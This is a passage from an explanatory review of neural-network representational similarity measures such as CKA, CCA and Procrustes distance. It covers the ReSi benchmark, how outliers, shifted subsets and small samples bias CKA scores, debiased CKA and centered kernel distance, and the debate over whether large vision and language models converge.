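Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect these measures to the information that a linear readout can extract from a layer. For a random target, meaning one number for each input, they find the weighted sum of each layer's neurons that best matches it, subject to a penalty. They then compare the two layers' predictions and average over random targets. The normalized average equals linear CKA if the penalty is on large weights, and the mean squared CCA correlation if it is on large outputs. Reading a direction in which activations vary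 little takes large weights, so CKA discounts that direction, unlike CCA.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalized layers guarantees similar readouts on average across prediction targets. The reverse doesn't always hold, so Procrustes is the stricter measure. The guarantee gives some reason to expect a link between distance and behaviour, but the average weights all targets equally, and most of them are arbitrary patterns that no network needs to predict.

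### Does behaviour provide a fair test?

The HANS result weakens the first warm-up test, which counted any strong response to the seed as a fault. Some differences between seeds do affect behaviour, and PWCCA, which failed that test, tracked them best. Ding and colleagues say their initial intuitions need refinement. The layer-matching test has a similar weakness, because a measure could pair every layer correctly and still miss important differences between seeds. However, the HANS networks differ only in their fine-tuning seed, while the warm-up test varied the pretraining seed, so much of the distance PWCCA found in the warm-up test could still be noise.

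The benchmark also assumes that networks with similar representations behave similarly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed mathematically that deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps, can match in representation or in function without matching in the other. The original argument for CCA relied on one way that networks with different representations can compute the same function, which is that the next layer can undo an invertible linear transformation. Networks that had to withstand noise in their weights had much less freedom and needed representations specific to the task. A weak correlation between distance and behaviour may therefore be due to the networks as much as to the measure.

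Stitching is a more direct test of function. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small added layer, then check how well the stitched network performs its task. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that similarity scores did not reliably indicate how well stitched networks performed. Stitched networks that worked well could have different CKA scores.

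Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only a handful of behaviours and kinds of variation. All their language models were versions of BERT, and all their image classifiers had the same architecture.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader benchmark, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets covering graphs, language and images.

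Two of the tests judge similarity measures by the networks' predictions, as Ding and colleagues did. The measured distance between two networks should increase with the difference in their accuracy in the first test, and with the difference in their individual outputs in the second. The second test is more informative, because two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

In the other four tests, the design of the experiment determines which representations should be similar. For three of them, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of networks under different conditions, and a good measure should find more similarity within a group than between groups. Depending on the test, the groups differed in how many training labels were random, how reliably a planted shortcut (such as a coloured dot on an image) predicted the label, or how heavily the training data had been altered.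 The researchers checked that the groups differed in accuracy and left out those that didn't separate clearly. In the last test, a good measure should rate layers close together in a network as more similar than layers far apart.

The table shows results for BERT on film reviews, followed by ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a 100-class image dataset. The prediction and layer tests use rank correlations. The three group tests use a score that reaches 1 when a measure separates the groups perfectly. Random similarity values would score about 0.29 on the group tests, except for BERT's altered-data test, which had only two groups and where they would score about 0.44.

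| Test | SVCCA | PWCCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy differences | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 |
| Output differences | 0.47 / 0.21 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 |
| Random labels | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 |
| Shortcuts | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 |
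| Layer order | 0.64 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 |

No measure ranks first in all three domains. Over all the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each example has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, does best for vision. Procrustes distance stays in the top half in all three domains, which supports the 2021 benchmark's finding that it is consistent. Procrustes had a narrow lead over CKA in that benchmark, but here CKA ranks above it for language. CCA-based measures generally do worse than those that align representations or compare similarities between examples.

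PWCCA's results depend heavily on the network. It orders BERT's layers perfectly but barely orders those of ResNet-18, and it separates the shortcut groups almost perfectly for ResNet-18 but hardly better than chance for BERT. The layer result for ResNet-18 needs some caution because the researchers had to shrink the convolutional layers before comparing them, which they call suboptimal.

The accuracy test, which roughly follows the 2021 procedure, gave mixed results even among language models. All four measures have negative correlations for BERT in the table. On the same film reviews, the correlations for ALBERT, a variant of BERT, were 0.66 with CKA and 0.34 with Procrustes, and those for the newer language model SmolLM2 were 0.48 and 0.46. The BERT result may be weak because the test uses ordinary accuracy, which usually varies much less between seeds than HANS accuracy does.

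Apart from the layer test, ReSi covers only each network's last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues also point out that they can't fully control what a network learns, so two networks in the same group may work differently inside.

The ReSi results also raise doubts about invariance to uniform scaling, which both sides accepted in 2019. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both representations to the same overall size. On the task of separating BERT models by their share of random labels, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the one without scored 0.86. For ResNet-18 networks trained on altered images, the version with scaling did better, scoring 0.71 against 0.58. Whether a measure should ignore overall size can therefore depend on whether size carries useful information in that comparison.

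## Where CKA scores mislead and what is still disputed

Deleting most of a layer's principal components can leave its CKA score almost unchanged, even when this removes useful information. CKA can also fall close to zero after a change that need not affect the rest of the network. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that one simple kind of change can cause such a drop, then retrained networks to produce almost any CKA scores they chose.

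### Shifted subsets and outliers

Take a layer's centred activations X and make a copy in which some examples move a distance c in one direction, while a subset S stays in place. The next layer can ignore the move entirely if its weights have no component along that direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) · √D.

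Here ρ is the share of examples that stay in place. The fraction compares the squared distance of S's mean from the centre with the average squared distance of all examples. D is the effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the principal components. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one component, and p if it is spread equally across all p components.

The limit arises because, after a large enough move, the copy's table of dot products mostly shows which examples moved. CKA then depends on how well the split between moved and unmoved examples matches the similarities in the original table, and the match is usually poor.

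An outlier is the special case where S is a single example. CKA subtracts the mean, so moving every example but one has the same effect as moving that one the other way. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the one left in place lies at the average distance from the centre, and the effective dimension is 10. The limit is then 1/9,999 × √10, or about 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 examples keep the same positions relative to each other. However, the outlier must end up roughly 70 times as far from the centre as a typical point before CKA falls even to 0.5.

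Moving a larger group of points changes CKA after a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and 10,000 more from a second cube whose centre was 1.1 away. They then moved the whole second cube in a random direction. Distances within each cube stayed the same, and a flat boundary could still separate the two, but linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, towards a calculated limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also dropped, except when it was set to consider only very close neighbours. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, moving one class of images away from the others reduced linear CKA to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

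Such a shift would barely change the plain CCA score, because the activations change along only one direction. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, with more examples than neurons, at least 999 of the 1,000 correlations would still equal 1. But in the outlier example, the squared Procrustes distance tends to 1.98, close to its maximum of 2. Davari and colleagues recommend using Procrustes distance alongside CKA, but both measures would mislead in the same way here.

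### Reshaping a network's CKA scores

Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network and display the results in a grid called a CKA map. Davari and colleagues took a convolutional network with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to match a map of their choosing while preserving its outputs. Accuracy was 85.4% after they made the first and last layers as similar as possible, 85.5% after they did the same for all layers, and 85.4% after they made all layers as different as possible. They also produced maps resembling a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

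Davari and colleagues did not specify how training should change the CKA scores. When they plotted the last hidden layer of one altered network, they found that training had moved part of a single class far from the other images, much as in their theorem.

The experiment shows that a network's accuracy does not determine its CKA map. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which are not trained to match a map. Davari and colleagues write that some of these shifts may never occur in many applications, and that they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. They urge the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with downloaded models.

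Outliers can distort CKA scores in ordinary networks. In 2020, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used CKA to show that very wide or deep networks contain a large block of similar layers. Later work by Nguyen and colleagues traced this block to a few dominant examples that resemble one another. Recomputing CKA without the most extreme examples is a simple way to check whether outliers explain a high score.

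### Scores inflated by chance

CKA still distinguishes layers that have more neurons than examples, where CCA gives every full-rank pair a score of 1. But chance inflates its scores too. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices. When both have p columns, it reduces to about

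CKA ≈ p/(n + p).

Two sets of 1,000 neurons that produce nothing but independent noise therefore score about 0.91 on 100 examples and 0.09 on 10,000.

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables, which hold each example's dot product with itself. For random activations of variance 1, every diagonal entry is about p, while the other entries vary around zero with a typical size of √p. When CKA multiplies the tables entry by entry, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel, but the diagonal contributes about np². Each table's sum of squares is about np² + n²p. Dividing the diagonal's contribution by this sum gives p/(n + p).

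This matters a lot in neuroscience, where recordings are expensive and examples are few. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain responses to the same pictures, recorded by fMRI (brain scans that track blood flow) and MEG (which measures magnetic fields). They shuffled the brain responses so that each went with the wrong picture. Shuffling lowered the CKA scores only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG, and replacing the brain data with random numbers also gave high scores.

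Their remedy is debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues had added in an update to their 2019 paper. It removes the diagonals and adjusts the remaining sums so that scores for unrelated data average zero. The shuffled and random data scored about zero on debiased CKA. Correctly paired data showed a small similarity for fMRI and none for MEG, so the high MEG scores from ordinary CKA were not evidence that the classifiers and the brain responded alike.

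Recording too few neurons can cause the opposite error. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) compared scores from a sample of neurons with scores for the whole population, keeping the inputs fixed. The sample scores were too low for both CKA and a version of SVCCA that keeps ten components. With few neurons, the estimated principal components mix the true ones together, which reduces their overlap with the other system's components. Estimates of strong components still resemble the true ones, but estimates of components below a certain strength, which depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons, are almost unrelated to them.

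Kang and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the population's eigenvalues fall off as a power law and estimating how fast. From this they calculate how much each sampled component should overlap with each true one, then search for the population overlaps that best explain the measurements. The method can recover only the leading components, and it assumes both that the power law is right and that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the population. *Contravariance Theory* points out that electrodes often sample a small patch of brain where neurons have similar responses, and recording more neurons from the same patch does not remove that bias.

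### Centered Kernel Distance

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, deal with limited inputs and limited neurons together. Their paper, from November 2026, studies a distance (CKD) built from the same parts as CKA:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 · HSIC(K, L),

where each table is first divided by its number of neurons. Ordinary estimates of these terms are biased because they include comparisons of an input or a neuron with itself. Leaving those out gives an unbiased estimate of each term, meaning one that is right on average over repeated samples. Adding and subtracting unbiased estimates gives another unbiased estimate, so CKD² has one too.

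CKA estimates can be biased even when the HSIC estimates behind them are right on average, because CKA divides one HSIC value by others, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Suppose the true numerator and denominator are both 1, and the numerator's estimate is always exact. If the denominator's estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it is right on average, but the ratio is either 2 or 0.67 and averages 1.33 instead of 1. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. Debiased CKA averages zero over random shufflings of the inputs, since shuffling leaves its denominator unchanged, but it can still be biased when the two systems are similar.

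They also show that, for two different systems with n inputs and p neurons recorded from each, the estimate's variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/n + 2/p, up to a constant. With 1,000 images and 100 neurons from each system, this sum is 0.021. Using ten times as many images would lower it only to 0.0201, but doubling the neurons would lower it to 0.011. They therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal. The rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, which is encouraging for studies that use natural images.

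Xiong and colleagues chose CKD because its statistics are tractable, and they don't claim it is a better measure in general. Unlike CKA, CKD isn't invariant to uniform scaling. They recommend using several measures together.

### Do large models converge?

These biases matter most when researchers compare models of different sizes. In 2024 Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one model is trained on images and another on text. But larger models usually have wider layers, and wider layers raise the CKA score expected by chance.

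Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify model depth as a second source of inflated scores. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so the highest score tends to be higher even if the models' representations have nothing in common.

They correct scores by repeatedly shuffling one model's inputs and recomputing the score each time. If t is the threshold that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. When a study reports the highest score over all layers, they also take the maximum over layers in each shuffle, so that t accounts for selecting the highest score.

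Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The table gives the correlation between each measure's score and the language model's capability. Two of the measures use only close neighbours. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the share of each example's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, and CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours.

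| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The trend in SVCCA scores also disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are close to each other, but find little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement of examples. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

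Shi, Han and colleagues objected in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself may have created the contrast. With n inputs and k neighbours, the average mKNN score for shuffled data is k/(n − 1) for every layer of every model. For CKA, the average is √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, so it varies from layer to layer and can grow with model size.

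When researchers calibrate the maximum score over layers, the threshold tends to depend on the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its threshold 0.10, while a large model's best score is 0.45 and its threshold 0.25. Calibration gives 0.33 for the small model and 0.27 for the large one, reversing their order. Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the LLaMA-1 family, where calibration changed CKA's trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the model, the trend of calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

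The objection is strong. Gröger and colleagues' threshold is a sound test of whether the best match between two models exceeds chance, but it doesn't make the adjusted scores comparable across models of different sizes. Comparing fixed layers avoids this problem but may miss the layers where two models agree most. Neither analysis shows that the overall arrangement converges.

Both papers find that mKNN rises with capability, but that result also depends on how researchers measure it. Koepke and co-authors reported in 2026 that the overlap between vision and language models drops sharply on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the size of the set. An example's ten nearest neighbours among a million inputs are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger set tests agreement on finer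 distinctions.

CKA and mKNN can also disagree without either being wrong. If one network stretches large distances more than small ones, every example keeps the same neighbours, but CKA can fall. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model of contrastive learning, which trains networks to place related inputs close together. Two networks trained with different versions of the objective converged to the same ordering of all distances, but the CKA between them stayed below 1.

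### What a score establishes

Researchers disagree about what can be concluded about two networks from a CKA score, even when outliers haven't distorted it and chance hasn't inflated it. The most favourable reading comes from Harvey and colleagues, who link such scores to agreement between linear readouts. They argue that the next layer can readily use whatever a linear readout can extract from a layer, so this information may reflect the layer's role in the network. Rotating or shifting the activations doesn't change how accurate such a readout can be, which justifies CKA's invariances in functional terms.

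Harvey and colleagues also offer alternatives to averaging over targets. Researchers can compare the readouts for one target they care about, or calculate the best and worst agreement over all targets. The worst case would expose a disagreement that the average hides.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that networks with matching readouts can still differ in their internal organisation. They trained two groups of small convolutional networks on MNIST. The ordinary networks learned only to classify digits. The others were also trained to pull together the responses of neurons preferring the same digit, which sorted the neurons into distinct clusters. Both groups reached about 98.5% accuracy, and each group's CKA with the ordinary networks averaged 0.976. Procrustes similarity did not differ significantly either.

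A measure that compares how the neurons' response patterns are arranged, instead of how the inputs are arranged, fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The clustered networks also relied on more class-specific pathways and classified 28.2% of heavily blurred digits correctly, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks. CKA can't detect the clustering directly because each entry in its tables sums over all the neurons, and many different sets of neurons give the same sums. Bertram and colleagues say their results limit the conclusions such measures can support but don't invalidate the measures. The networks clearly differ in organisation, but the difference in behaviour is small and was measured on one simple task.

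Similarity between networks is also weak evidence that they have learned well. Morcos and colleagues had hoped to predict test accuracy from the similarity of networks trained from different seeds. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained networks on separate noisy datasets and found that more similar networks did not always perform better on new data. They proved this for a simple linear network and observed it in nonlinear ones. Their measure was based on neighbours, so the result doesn't test CKA or PWCCA directly.

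Low scores are open to challenge as well. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function while CKA between their layers tends to zero. Start with a layer of two neurons whose centred responses are uncorrelated and equally strong. In one network, replace the first neuron with M copies and divide its outgoing weights equally among them. In the other, do the same to the second neuron. Neither change affects the output, but linear CKA between the two layers is

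CKA = 2M/(M² + 1).

The CKA score is 1 when M is 1, about 0.20 when M is 10 and 0.02 when M is 100. An invertible linear transformation still maps one layer to the other, so CCA gives 1 when applied to the two directions the layers use.

This is consistent with Harvey and colleagues' interpretation of CKA, in which readouts are penalized for large weights. A readout can use M copies of a neuron with much smaller weights than it needs for a single neuron, so duplicating a neuron reduces the penalty for reading its signal. CKA is sensitive to this reduction, even though the next layer has adjusted its weights to cancel the effect of the duplication. Supporters of CCA and CKA were divided in 2019 over the same question of whether this counts as a real difference between the networks.

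*Contravariance Theory* proposes to remove the ambiguity by counting each distinct kind of neuron once before computing CKA, which restores the score to 1 in this example. It also proves that if two networks have no redundant neurons, are trained on sufficiently hard tasks, and match up to a linear transformation in adjacent layers, then their individual neurons must match too. The choice of measure then matters much less. Whether real networks come close enough to this ideal is still unknown.
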